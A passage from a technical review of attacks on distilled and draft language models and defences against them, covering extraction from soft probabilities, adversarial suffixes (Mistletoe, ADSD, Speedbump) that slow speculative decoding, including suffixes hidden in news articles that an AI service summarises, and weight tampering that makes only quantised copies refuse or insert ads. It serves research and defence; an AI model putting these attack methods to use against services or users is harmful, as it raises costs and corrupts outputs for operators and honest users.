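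How much the teacher's outputs were softened does not explain the difference. At temperature 10, the CIFAR-10 teacher's median confidence was 42%, the same as the CIFAR-100 teacher's at temperature 4, but the CIFAR-10 student lost 5.2 points. The number of classes does not explain it either, since Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes but gave a smaller gain than CIFAR-100. The Tiny-ImageNet teacher, which had been pretrained on ImageNet, was more confident.

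Without softening, the probabilities hardly improved the student's accuracy over hard labels. On CIFAR-100 it reached 47.3% with probabilities and 47.0% with hard labels, and on CIFAR-10 it reached 81.4% and 81.6%.

An attacker can soften the probabilities without the company's help. Raising each probability to the power 1/4 and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives exactly the soft prediction at temperature 4. The attacker only needs the probabilities to enough decimal places. Rounding them to four places removes most of the information from the CIFAR-10 teacher but leaves some from the CIFAR-100 teacher.

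### Withholding or changing soft predictions

One defence is to return only hard labels. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers of language models have restricted access to token probabilities to protect their models. But the hard-label attacks in *Contract And Conquer* still succeeded on every image, with somewhat larger changes to the images. Withholding a server's outputs would not stop DIVA's attacker from reconstructing a missing original either, because that attacker gets soft predictions from the student on the device.

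Query limits may also miss these attacks. Ullah and Khojasteh cite a campaign that used more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Anthropic's language model Claude. Attacking one image with 30 or even 500 queries is much harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

Alternatively, a company can return misleading probabilities. Some earlier defences distorted them by a fixed rule, which an attacker could learn to reverse. ADS-C, the defence that Ullah and Khojasteh propose, computes a different distortion for each image:

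$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + \lambda(x)\,\Delta(x)\big)$$

The company keeps its own small student and estimates, for each class, whether learning to give that class more probability would make the student worse. If so, $\Delta$ is positive for that class. The company sets the strength $\lambda(x)$ as high as possible, up to a chosen maximum, without changing the top class. Suppose the top class leads its only rival by 2 in log-probability, and each unit of strength reduces that lead by 10. To keep a lead of 0.05, the strength can be at most $(2 - 0.05)/10 = 0.195$.

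Every user still receives the same top answer, but a student trained on the altered probabilities is much less accurate.

| Student trained on | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original soft predictions | 47.3% | 81.4% |
| Altered soft predictions | 30.0% | 51.8% |
| Hard labels | 47.0% | 81.6% |

An attacker who notices the distortion can ignore the probabilities and train on the top class, which the defence never changes, and loses almost nothing by doing so on these two datasets. The defence does more against an attacker who would have softened the original probabilities, as on CIFAR-100. Honest users who need accurate probabilities, such as for estimating risk, also receive the distorted ones.

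Repeating a query does not help the attacker, because the distortion for a given image is always the same. Ullah and Khojasteh leave open whether an attacker could estimate the distortion and subtract it. They measured only the copied student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher, not whether adversarial examples computed on the student would still transfer.

Experiments with language models suggest that attackers will adapt to defences. ADS-C is based on antidistillation sampling, which changes a language model's choice of words so that its answers are less useful for training a student. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested antidistillation sampling against a student that weights answers by how useful they are. At each training step, the student estimates how much each answer would reduce its error on a separate set of problems, and gives exponentially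 more weight to those that would reduce it more. Some of the defended answers degenerated into one repeated word, and the student gives these very little weight.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an ordinary student trained on the defended answers solved 34%. The adaptive student solved 52%, close to the 57% it reached without the defence. On MATH, a harder set, adapting raised the score from 9% to 13%, compared with 15% without the defence. The defence also lowered the teacher's score on GSM8K from 87% to 82% and almost tripled the time it took to generate answers.

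This attack only reweighted answers the student already had. An attacker who could also choose the questions or request more answers might recover more. Libon and colleagues likewise found that how effective a defence looks depends on how many queries the attacker can make and which features the service offers. ADS-C has not yet been tested against a student trained on reweighted data, and its distortions may be harder to filter out than a repeated word.

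## Making a language model's draft and target models disagree

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token normally takes a full pass through the network. *Speculative decoding* reduces the number of passes by running a small model, the *drafter*, alongside the large one, the *target*. The drafter is often a student of the target. The method saves time only while the two models agree. If an attacker makes them disagree, the target still determines the text, but producing it takes longer and costs more.

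### How speculative decoding works

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, described the method within a few months of each other. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The drafter proposes the next few tokens, one after another.
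2. The target computes its own probabilities at all those positions in a single pass.
3. Working from left to right, the system accepts each drafted token $v$ with probability $\min(1, p(v)/q(v))$, where $p$ is the target's probability and $q$ is the drafter's.
4. At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token. If it accepts the whole draft, the same target pass supplies one extra token.

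Every cycle produces at least one token. Leviathan and colleagues made T5-XXL, a Google language model, run 2 to 3 times as fast with identical outputs. Chen and colleagues reported that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla ran 2 to 2.5 times as fast.

The drafter proposes token $v$ with probability $q(v)$, so the average chance of acceptance is

$$\sum_v q(v)\min\Big(1, \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\Big) = \sum_v \min\big(p(v), q(v)\big)$$

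This is the overlap of the two distributions. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have no token in common.

After a rejection, the system draws the replacement from the tokens to which the target gives more probability than the drafter does, in proportion to the excess:

$$r(v) = \frac{[p(v)-q(v)]_+}{\sum_w [p(w)-q(w)]_+}$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero. The denominator equals the chance of rejection. Token $v$ therefore appears with total probability $\min(p(v), q(v)) + [p(v)-q(v)]_+$, which is exactly $p(v)$. However poor the drafter is, the text follows the target's distribution.

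If the three classes in the earlier example are tokens, the teacher's soft predictions $p = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05)$ are the target model's distribution and the student's $q = (0.70, 0.05, 0.25)$ are the draft model's. The overlap is 0.70 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.80, so the system rejects one drafted token in five on average. Every rejected token is the third, and the system always replaces it with the second. This raises the second token's probability from 0.05 to 0.25, which matches the target model's.

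Under *greedy decoding*, the target always chooses its most probable token, and the system accepts a draft token only if it matches. The two models therefore agree whenever they have the same hard label, meaning the token they rank highest, even if their soft predictions differ. With sampling, agreement depends on the full soft predictions.

### What a rejection costs

Suppose the drafter proposes four tokens and the system accepts each with probability $a$, provided it has accepted all the earlier ones. The average number of tokens per target pass is

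$$1 + a + a^2 + a^3 + a^4$$

where the 1 is the token that the target always supplies. With $a = 0.9$ the sum is about 4.1, and with $a = 0.4$ it is about 1.65. A 1,000-token answer would take about 244 target passes in the first case and 606 in the second.

Early rejections slow decoding the most, because every draft token after a rejection is discarded. If the acceptance rate is 0.9 at the first three positions of a four-token draft and 0.4 at the last, decoding averages 3.7 tokens per target-model pass. If the 0.4 comes at the first position instead, the average is 2.4.

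### Which drafters imitate the target

Not every drafter is a student. The following methods include several that *A Survey on Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024) describes:

| Method | Source of the draft | Relation to the target |
|---|---|---|
| DistillSpec | A separate small model | Distilled from the target |
| Medusa, Hydra | Extra prediction heads attached to the target | Trained for one target |
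| EAGLE, EAGLE-2, EAGLE-3 | A small network that reads the target's internal features | Trained for one target |
| Speculative sampling (SpS) | A separate small model | May be a ready-made model |
| SSD | Some of the target's own layers | Part of the target, much like a pruned copy |
| Prompt lookup decoding (PLD) | Matching text copied from the prompt | No imitation |
| REST | Text retrieved from a datastore | No imitation |

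Drafting by retrieval works because much generated text repeats its source, as when a summary reuses phrases from an article. A retrieval drafter doesn't produce probabilities, so attacks that need them don't work on it.

### Three attacks and their objectives

Three studies from 2026 describe attacks on this process that add a short string of tokens, a *suffix*, to the input. The attacker uses gradients to choose the suffix in advance and does not alter either model.

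Sun, Dai and colleagues published the first of these attacks, *Mistletoe*, in May 2026. It raises a rejection score, the average of $-\log p(v)$ over the drafted tokens, which lowers the target's probability $p$ for whatever the drafter proposes. It also limits the KL divergence between the target's predictions without and with the suffix, much as DIVA tries to avoid fooling the original model.

These two aims conflict because a good drafter proposes the tokens that the target prefers. Mistletoe therefore takes the gradient of the rejection score and removes the component along the gradient of the KL divergence. It uses the remainder and a term that reduces the divergence to shortlist replacement tokens for the suffix. It then tests the resulting suffixes on the model and discards any that exceed the limit.

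Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, followed in July with an attack called ADSD. Its objective, Soft-Collapse, is

$$\mathrm{SC}(q,p) = \sum_v q(v)\,\Big[\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}\Big]_+$$

This score is the KL divergence from drafter to target, summed only over tokens to which the drafter gives more probability than the target does. The system always accepts the other tokens, so a larger gap there would not help the attacker. In the three-token example, only the third token counts, and the score is $0.25\log 5 \approx 0.40$. ADSD subtracts a penalty for changing the target's predictions.

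Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, directly estimate how many drafted tokens the system will accept. With estimated acceptance $\alpha_j$ at position $j$ of an $m$-token draft, their attack minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{i}\alpha_j$$

The products account for the greater slowdown caused by an early rejection. Speedbump-P sets $\alpha_j$ to the target's probability for the drafted token, so it needs only the drafted tokens and also works against drafters that use retrieval. Speedbump-D uses the overlap between the draft and target distributions, so it needs the drafter's full probability distributions. Neither version penalises changes to the text by default.

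### Where the attacker can put the suffix

All three attacks need the target's weights while they search for the suffix, but they assume different kinds of control over the input.

| | Mistletoe | ADSD | Speedbump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 20 tokens, new for each prompt | 5 tokens, shared by all prompts | 20 tokens, shared within a task |
| Position | End of the prompt | After the marker that opens the model's turn | Inside the question or article |
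| Targets | Vicuna 7B and 13B | Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Vicuna 7B and 13B |
| Check on the output | Perplexity and repetition | Task scores | Task scores and perplexity |

Jones and colleagues imagine a news publisher that hides a suffix in an article to make it expensive for an AI service to summarise. The publisher controls the article but not the instructions around it. ADSD's prompt template puts the suffix where the model's answer begins, and such an attacker could not normally insert text there. Mistletoe requires a new search for every prompt, so its attacker must know the prompt in advance.

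### How much the attacks slow the models

Sun and colleagues tested five kinds of trained drafter on dialogue, Python programming and school mathematics. Mistletoe reduced the average number of tokens per target pass by 27% to 29%. The largest drop was from 5.95 to 2.79, with EAGLE-3 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K.

They also report that the speed-up fell by about half, but their timings are hard to reconcile with their token counts. A cycle takes at least as long as an ordinary target pass, so the speed-up should not exceed the number of tokens per pass. Yet they list Medusa without an attack as 3.39 times faster on GSM8K, with only 2.51 tokens per pass. The ordinary decoder used for comparison may have been unnecessarily slow, which would inflate the absolute speed-ups, so the token counts are the safer measure.

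The main test of ADSD used a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters as the target and one with 0.5 billion as the drafter. On GSM8K, ADSD raised the average time per answer by 62.3%, from 26.05 to 42.29 seconds. A suffix from random search raised it by 16.0%, and one from an adapted version of GCG, a standard gradient-guided search, raised it by 37.5%.

Time per answer depends on both generation speed and output length, and the outputs in these comparisons could differ in length. On GSM8K, tokens per second fell by 36.1%, which accounts for most of the delay. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, time rose by 141.8%, but tokens per second fell by only 30.5%, which would explain a 44% increase. Longer outputs probably account for much of the rest. The absolute times are also puzzling because, at 81 tokens per second, an answer at the stated limit of 512 tokens should take about six seconds,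 not 26.

ADSD had its largest effect on EAGLE-3, whose speed fell by 76.9%. The number of accepted tokens per cycle fell from 3.926 to 0.908. Because the second figure is below one, the count must leave out the token that the target model always supplies. With that token included, output fell from 4.9 to 1.9 tokens per cycle, or 61%, so rejected drafts don't explain the whole loss of speed.

Jones and colleagues tested seven methods on GSM8K, HumanEval and summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The table gives Speedbump-P's average effects on Vicuna-13B under greedy decoding.

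| Task | Loss of speed-up | Loss of tokens per pass | Loss of output quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 18.0% | 18.5% | 39.1% (accuracy) |
| HumanEval | 12.2% | 10.1% | 8.3% (share of programs that pass) |
| News summaries | 36.8% | 42.6% | 47.7% (overlap with a reference summary) |

In the worst case, EAGLE-3 fell from 5.68 to 1.77 tokens per pass on the summaries, so the target needed 3.2 times as many passes per token. Random suffixes hardly changed the results on GSM8K or the summaries, but they lowered tokens per pass on HumanEval by up to 0.31, and several optimised attacks did no better there.

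Some attacks made speculative decoding slower than ordinary decoding. When SpS generated summaries by sampling, it averaged 2.12 tokens per cycle of drafting and verification and ran 1.32 times as fast as ordinary decoding. Each cycle therefore took about as long as generating 1.6 tokens by ordinary decoding, so SpS had to average more than that to save time. Speedbump-P reduced the average to 1.45 tokens, and the speed fell to 0.90 times that of ordinary decoding.

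### Whether the output stays normal

Sun and colleagues say that Mistletoe preserves output quality, but their measurements support this only weakly. *Perplexity* measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and lower values usually mean more natural text. With EAGLE-3 on GSM8K, the attack raised the perplexity of the outputs from 2.5 to 49.2, about twenty times the normal value. Maximising rejection alone raised it much further, to 334.1.

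The limits on the KL divergence were loose too, at 5 nats for GSM8K, 7 for the dialogue questions and 15 for HumanEval. If the target was almost certain of its next token, a limit of 5 nats would let that token's probability fall to about 0.7%, and a limit of 15 would let it fall to about 0.00003%. Mistletoe's tests did not measure whether the mathematics answers were right, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity and repetition do not fully measure correctness.

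Jones and colleagues tested the trade-off by adding a KL penalty to their own attacks on GSM8K, using four drafting methods. As they raised the penalty from zero to its highest setting, most configurations recovered 70% to 93% of the lost accuracy but gave up 66% to 95% of the reduction in tokens per pass. Most of the slowdown had come from making the target write unusual text, which the drafter predicted badly.

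Speedbump-D against SpS was the exception, reducing tokens per pass by 12% to 16% at every penalty. SpS's drafter is a separate model that processes the suffix itself, so the attack can change the drafter's predictions without changing the target's. The drafters in Medusa, Hydra and EAGLE use the target's internal states instead, so their predictions are harder to separate from the target's.

ADSD's main test also used a separate drafter, which may explain why its results look more like this exception. Without its KL penalty, the attack reduced accepted tokens per cycle from 6.028 to 3.459 and accuracy from 82.1% to 70.3%. Adding the penalty brought accuracy back to 80.2% and kept about nine-tenths of the reduction in accepted tokens. The suffix's placement and the solved examples in each prompt may have helped the target recover.

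The text can look abnormal even when the final number is correct. In two examples from Wang and colleagues, the answer starts with a stray fragment, such as a programming identifier, before the target solves the problem correctly. The same suffix did more damage on other tasks. The share of HumanEval programs that passed their tests fell from 82.9% to 68.3%, and the summaries lost nearly four-fifths of their overlap with the reference texts.

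The evidence therefore supports a modest, hard-to-notice slowdown when the drafter is a separate model. No one has demonstrated a large slowdown that leaves the text unchanged. An attacker who only wants to raise a company's costs may not care whether the text changes, but the company is more likely to investigate if its summaries become nonsense.

### Rerunning the rival objectives

Jones and colleagues also put the rejection scores from Mistletoe and ADSD into their own search, with one suffix for all GSM8K problems. Averaged over SpS, EAGLE-2 and Hydra, the results were:

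| Objective | Tokens per target pass |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3.70 |
| Mistletoe's score | 3.56 |
| ADSD's score | 3.42 |
| Speedbump-P | 3.09 |
| Speedbump-D | 2.90 |
| Speedbump-P, with more weight on the start of the answer | 2.30 |

The logarithm probably explains much of the difference. Suppose the drafter gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the target gives it one in a million. The system already rejects that token almost every time. If the attack lowers the target's probability to one in a trillion, the token's contribution to Soft-Collapse rises from 1.15 to 2.53, but the acceptance rate hardly changes. Speedbump's estimates are probabilities, so they also hardly change once rejection is nearly certain, and the attack gains little by lowering the target's probability further.

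The products in Speedbump's objective mattered less. Replacing them with a plain average of the acceptance estimates gave 2.97 tokens with the first estimate and 2.64 with the second, which was slightly better for the attacker than the full objectives. The exact ranking is uncertain because the comparison used three drafting methods and results varied widely between random seeds.

The rerun does not show how the complete rival attacks would perform. It left out Mistletoe's gradient projection, both KL constraints and the original suffix positions. It also used one suffix for all problems, whereas Mistletoe fits a new one to each prompt. In the rerun, Mistletoe's score lowered EAGLE-2's tokens per pass on GSM8K from 4.97 to 4.80. In the original study, the complete attack lowered them from 4.91 to 3.25.

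### Transfer to other drafters and targets

An attacker may know which public model a company uses but not which drafter. Speedbump-P still works well in that case. On GSM8K, suffixes computed with SpS reduced tokens per pass by an average of 1.20 across the other six methods, compared with 0.73 for suffixes made for each method. The SpS suffixes kept about 70% of the effect on the summaries, but transfer was weak on HumanEval.

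Mistletoe's suffixes also transferred between drafters for the same target. On GSM8K, suffixes made for EAGLE-3 lowered Medusa's tokens per pass from 2.51 to 1.67, while suffixes made for Medusa itself lowered them only to 2.32. This would make sense if Mistletoe, like Speedbump-P, works mainly by changing the target's text, since every drafter would then have to predict the same unusual continuation.

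Changing the target gives the opposite pattern. Speedbump-P attacks the target's text, and it kept only 12% to 43% of its effect when Jones and colleagues moved suffixes between the two sizes of Vicuna. Speedbump-D attacks the drafter's predictions, so it transferred almost completely when both targets used the same SpS drafter. On GSM8K and the summaries, it had almost no effect on other drafters.

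### Countermeasures

The attack can do only limited harm, because the operator can always turn speculative decoding off. That restores ordinary speed but loses the speedup, as the attacker wanted. Wang and colleagues suggest that a server could monitor the share of drafted tokens it accepts and switch to ordinary decoding only when that share drops, though the first attacked requests would still be slow.

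Filtering inputs by perplexity may catch a nonsensical suffix, but a five-token suffix barely changes the average perplexity of a long prompt, and an attacker can add a term favouring fluent text to the objective. Measuring perplexity over shorter passages would be more sensitive, but it would also require more computation and raise more false alarms. Checking the model's answers would miss attacks that leave those answers correct.

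Changing the drafter should help against Speedbump-D but not much against Speedbump-P. Changing the target should help against Speedbump-P, though it may make answers worse or more expensive. Changing the checking procedure seems to offer little protection, since ADSD lowered accepted tokens by about 39% under token-by-token checking and under two newer schemes that check blocks of tokens. None of the three studies tested a complete defence.

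None of them attacked a commercial service either. Jones and colleagues processed one request at a time, while real servers process many together. Processing requests together reduces the speed-up that an attack can remove, but work wasted on one request may then delay other people's requests.

### Wrong answers from the small model alone

These attacks slow down a pair of draft and target models, whereas DIVA causes a student to make errors on inputs that its teacher still gets right. Apart from searches for differences in refusals, no published attack appears to search for inputs that a distilled or quantised language model gets wrong and its teacher gets right.

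ADSD unintentionally came close to an attack that fools the drafter but not the target. Given the same suffix and mathematics question, the 0.5-billion-parameter drafter alone wrote irrelevant text about Android programming, while the full system, whose output follows the target's distribution, reached the correct answer. A second example, with the 32-billion-parameter target, had the same outcome. But these are two selected examples, the drafter was a ready-made model, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

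The best evidence on distilled models comes from work on code analysis. *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025) reports four attacks on CodeBERT and on students distilled from it by two methods, AVATAR and MORPH. The models had to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The attacks needed only the models' outputs. All four renamed variables, and one of them, CODA, also rewrote the code's structure without changing what it does. The table shows how often each attack changed a correct answer.

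| Attack | Teacher | AVATAR student | MORPH student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 16.9% | 48.6% | 33.2% |
| MHM | 32.2% | 61.9% | 44.3% |
| WIR-Random | 29.3% | 56.8% | 30.9% |
| CODA | 30.6% | 66.9% | 50.9% |

On unaltered code, the teacher was 96.7% accurate and the students 93.1% and 95.7%, so ordinary tests showed little of the difference. The gap was much smaller for GraphCodeBERT, a related model, and sometimes went the other way.

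Awal and colleagues attacked each model separately, so the figures are not joint success rates, but they are some evidence that a joint attack could work. If a direct attack on the teacher finds nearly every program on which the teacher can fail, the student's altered programs can fool the teacher in at most about 17% of cases under ALERT. At least about 32% would then fool only the AVATAR student. Running the teacher on the programs that fooled the student would show how many fool only the student, and it would need no new attack.

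*Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks* found that small changes to code, such as replacing parameter names with synonyms, made distilled models 440% more likely than the originals to misclassify matching code. The paper introduced MORPH, which trains students on altered code to reduce this weakness. For ordinary text, the earlier *RoSearch* (2021) reports that direct attacks cut the accuracy of students distilled from BERT from about 90% to 6% or 7%, a larger drop than the teacher's.

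Quantised models do not show the same consistent weakness. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) compared full-precision and quantised versions of models that write code, and the quantised versions withstood altered prompts better in 59.72% of the experiments. That figure measures how often the quantised version did better, not how often one version was right and the other wrong on the same prompt.

An attacker who tampers with a model's weights before someone else quantises it can make only the quantised copy misbehave. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), quantised copies of a tampered Llama model refused 21.7% to 29.3% of harmless requests, compared with 1.5% for the tampered model at full precision. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) used a similar method to insert advertisements, which appeared in up to 75.73% of the quantised model's answers but rarely in the full-precision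 model's.

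## Training students on the inputs where they differ most from the teacher

An engineer who controls both models can run a differential attacker's search before release. For each training image, the search finds nearby inputs on which the teacher and student differ most, and the engineer trains the student to match the teacher there. This is a form of *adversarial distillation*, which trains a small network on attacked images with the help of a robust teacher. Most such work aims to make the student resist ordinary attacks, but the same training should also leave a differential attacker fewer differences to exploit.

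### From a fixed target to a moving one

A student that learns only from unaltered images often doesn't inherit its teacher's robustness. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) distilled an adversarially trained ResNet18 into the smaller MobileNetV2 using only unaltered images. Under a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, the teacher's robust accuracy was 44.46% and the student's was 38.21%. A larger teacher reached 56.61%, but its student reached only 21.69%.

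Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) attacks the student during training. It finds the change to an image that most raises the student's loss on the correct label, then trains the student to give the altered image the same soft prediction that the teacher gives the original. With the ResNet18 teacher, this raised the student's robust accuracy to 50.22%, higher than the teacher's.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021) introduced RSLAD, which also replaces the hard label in the search with the teacher's soft prediction for the original image. They tested it with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks designed to get past gradient masking that can defeat plain PGD. A ResNet-18 student's accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.49% with RSLAD and 49.19% with ARD.

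ARD and RSLAD both treat the teacher's answer as constant within the perturbation budget. In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, dropped that assumption. With $p$ for the teacher's soft prediction and $q_\theta$ for that of a student with weights $\theta$, their method, AdaAD, solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(x')\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big]$$

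The inner maximisation is a differential attack, which changes the input and keeps both networks fixed. The outer minimisation keeps that input and changes only the student's weights.

| Method | The search moves the student's prediction away from | The student then learns to match |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | The correct hard label | The teacher's prediction for the original image |
| RSLAD | The teacher's prediction for the original image | The teacher's prediction for the original image |
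| AdaAD | The teacher's prediction for the altered image | The teacher's prediction for the altered image |

In the linear example, ordinary training leaves the student with a margin of $3a + 4b$, while the teacher's is $3a + b$. A search for the largest difference moves $b$ to 0.3 or −0.3, where the margins differ by 0.9. Adding these inputs makes the training data span both dimensions, so the student can recover the teacher's weights exactly by matching the teacher's margin on each input. A fixed target would instead train the student to keep the same margin whatever the value of $b$, which pushes its weight on $b$ towards zero, although the teacher's weight is 1.

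Huang and colleagues argue that fixed targets make a student too smooth in this way, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. They tested this by raising the perturbation budget used in training from 8/255 to 32/255 while still attacking the finished students at 8/255. The AdaAD student's accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.06% to 52.86%, just above its teacher's 51.79%. Every other method they tried fell below 60% on unaltered images and below 40% under attack.

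### Mismatched examples and the teacher's gradient

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *AdvFunMatch*, arrived at nearly the same objective in the same year. They put the teacher first in the KL divergence and added a term for the original image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,q_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

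with $\lambda = 0.9$. They call the input that the search finds a *mismatched example*. In their illustration, an ordinary adversarial example computed on the student moves both models' predictions away from the correct class, and the two predictions still largely agree. The mismatched example separates them. This is the transfer problem that a differential attacker faces, and it also limits training, because a student learns little from an input on which it already matches its teacher.

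To test the search itself, they trained several ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 and changed only how they found the altered images.

| Search | Steps | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the hard label | 10 | 85.42% | 48.99% |
| Away from the teacher's prediction for the original image | 10 | 84.99% | 49.58% |
| Mismatched, without the teacher's gradient | 2 | 81.50% | 44.81% |
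| Mismatched, without the teacher's gradient | 10 | 84.36% | 49.96% |
| Mismatched, with the teacher's gradient | 2 | 87.93% | 51.47% |
| Mismatched, with the teacher's gradient | 10 | 86.67% | 52.53% |

Searching for two steps with the teacher's gradient gave a more robust student than searching for ten without it, though ten steps with it worked best. Without this gradient, which is the teacher's term in the KL gradient, the search still recomputes the teacher's prediction after every step but chooses each step as if that prediction would stay the same. Recomputing the prediction added only 0.4 points over holding it fixed. Including the gradient added another 2.6 points at ten steps and 6.7 at two.

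The ablation suggests that an attacker who can only query the teacher, and so lacks this gradient, would find smaller differences, but it measures the trained students' robustness rather than how often attacks succeed. A defender can also use inputs for which the search pushes the teacher into an error. These are useless to the attacker because they cannot count as joint successes, but they still reveal differences that training can remove, though the student may then learn the teacher's mistakes.

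Computing the teacher's gradient adds to training time. Wu and colleagues calculate that their two-step search is faster than a ten-step attack on the student alone only if a pass through the teacher takes less than four times as long as a pass through the student. With a ResNet-18 teacher and a MobileNetV2 student, the two-step search took 35 seconds per epoch, compared with 98 for the ten-step attack. With a much larger teacher and a ResNet-18 student, it took 94 seconds, compared with 56 for the ten-step attack.

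### What produced the 58.30% result

The best ResNet-18 student in *AdvFunMatch* reached 58.30% under AutoAttack. Its teacher was a WideResNet-28-10 with 67.31%, which other researchers had trained for 2,400 epochs with 20 million generated images. The student's own training also went well beyond the basic method:

| Training of the student | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Two-step search, 300 epochs | 51.47% |
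| Also enlarging the training budget at random by up to 6/255 | 52.40% |
| Also altering the training images with AutoAugment and CutMix | 56.71% |
| Also training for 1,000 epochs | 58.30% |

AutoAugment, which applies combinations of image transformations selected by an automated search, also helps other methods. With the same teacher, adding AutoAugment raised RSLAD from 49.03% to 52.29% and Wu and colleagues' own method from 52.40% to 55.40%. Their method led RSLAD by a little over three points with or without AutoAugment, and about one of those points may come from the larger training budget.

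### Separate inputs for the student and the teacher

*Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu et al., October 2026) describes CGARD, which searches for two altered versions of each image, one for the student and one for the teacher, that maximise the difference between the two models' predictions. The teacher's version must not give the teacher a higher loss on the correct label than the original image does. If a step breaks this rule, the search resets the teacher's version to the original image.

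The student then learns to make its prediction on its own altered image match two teacher predictions, one for that same image and one for the teacher's version. The constraint has a similar purpose to the term in DIVA that keeps the teacher's confidence high. But DIVA needs a single image to give both models, and CGARD does not search for one.

With a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, CGARD reached 52.46% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 52.02% for AdaAD, but was 1.32 points less accurate on unaltered images. The AutoAttack difference is 44 of the 10,000 test images, and Li and colleagues give no range across repeated training runs. However, CGARD also had the highest AutoAttack accuracy in the three other combinations of student and dataset, by 0.49 to 0.72 points, which makes a small real gain more plausible.

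The separate search doesn't seem to be enough on its own. CGARD's accuracy under AutoAttack exceeded AdaAD's only when the student learned from both teacher predictions. With only the teacher's prediction for the student's image, accuracy was 51.83%, slightly below AdaAD's, and with only the other prediction it was 51.84%.

### Why figures from different papers cannot be compared

AdvFunMatch's 58.30% and CGARD's 52.46% come from different teachers and training lengths, so the gap of almost six points doesn't measure how much better AdvFunMatch is. CGARD's teacher resisted AutoAttack on 54.33% of images, 13 points fewer than AdvFunMatch's, and its student trained for 300 epochs instead of 1,000. RSLAD is a useful control because all four papers in the next table used it to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For the AdvFunMatch paper, the table gives the RSLAD result from 300 epochs with simple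 flips and crops.

| Experiment | Teacher | RSLAD student | Students trained on the largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zi and colleagues | 53.08% | 51.49% | None |
| Huang and colleagues | 57.71% | 48.66% | AdaAD: 51.37% |
| Wu and colleagues | 67.31% | 49.03% | AdvFunMatch: 52.40% |
| Li and colleagues | 54.33% | 51.49% | AdaAD: 52.02%, CGARD: 52.46% |

RSLAD gave results almost three points apart, and its two weakest students came from the two strongest teachers. Within each paper, searching for the largest difference between student and teacher beat RSLAD, with leads ranging from 0.5 to 3.4 points across papers. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the teacher and the training schedule. No one appears to have tested AdvFunMatch and CGARD with the same teacher.

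A strong teacher can do much more harm than this. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) used RSLAD to train ResNet-18 students from different public teachers and measured the share of adversarial examples computed on the student that "remain effective" against the teacher.

| Teacher, AutoAttack | Examples that remain effective against the teacher | Student, AutoAttack |
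|---|---|---|
| 56.94% | 98.1% | 52.21% |
| 64.20% | 67.7% | 50.94% |
| 73.71% | 19.9% | 44.07% |
| 63.38% | 14.9% | 41.08% |

The two teachers in the lower rows stayed very confident on the student's adversarial examples. Their soft predictions were therefore almost hard labels, and their students overfitted, losing 5 to 7 points of robust accuracy between their best and last epochs.

In the middle column, "effective" probably covers smaller changes to the teacher's output as well as wrong answers. The first teacher withstands AutoAttack on most test images, so a transfer attack could not fool it on 98.1% of training images. The column is therefore probably not the reverse of a joint success rate, although it looks like one.

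In later theoretical work, Lee and Chung connect the problem to training images that a small student cannot learn to classify robustly. If the teacher is confident about these images, the student memorises noise, while an uncertain teacher suppresses this memorisation. A search for the largest difference may repeatedly select such images because the student can never match the teacher on them.

Another response is to change the teacher. *CARD* (2026) freezes the student and searches for the altered image on which the teacher's prediction differs most from the student's prediction for the original. It then trains the teacher to reduce this difference. This would not suit a company that wants to keep an original model it has already validated.

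### Searching without real images

Searching for inputs where the student and teacher differ most can also supply training images when an engineer has the teacher but not its data. Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, trained a generator to produce images that maximise the KL divergence from teacher to student. After each generator update, the student took ten steps to match the teacher on the new images.

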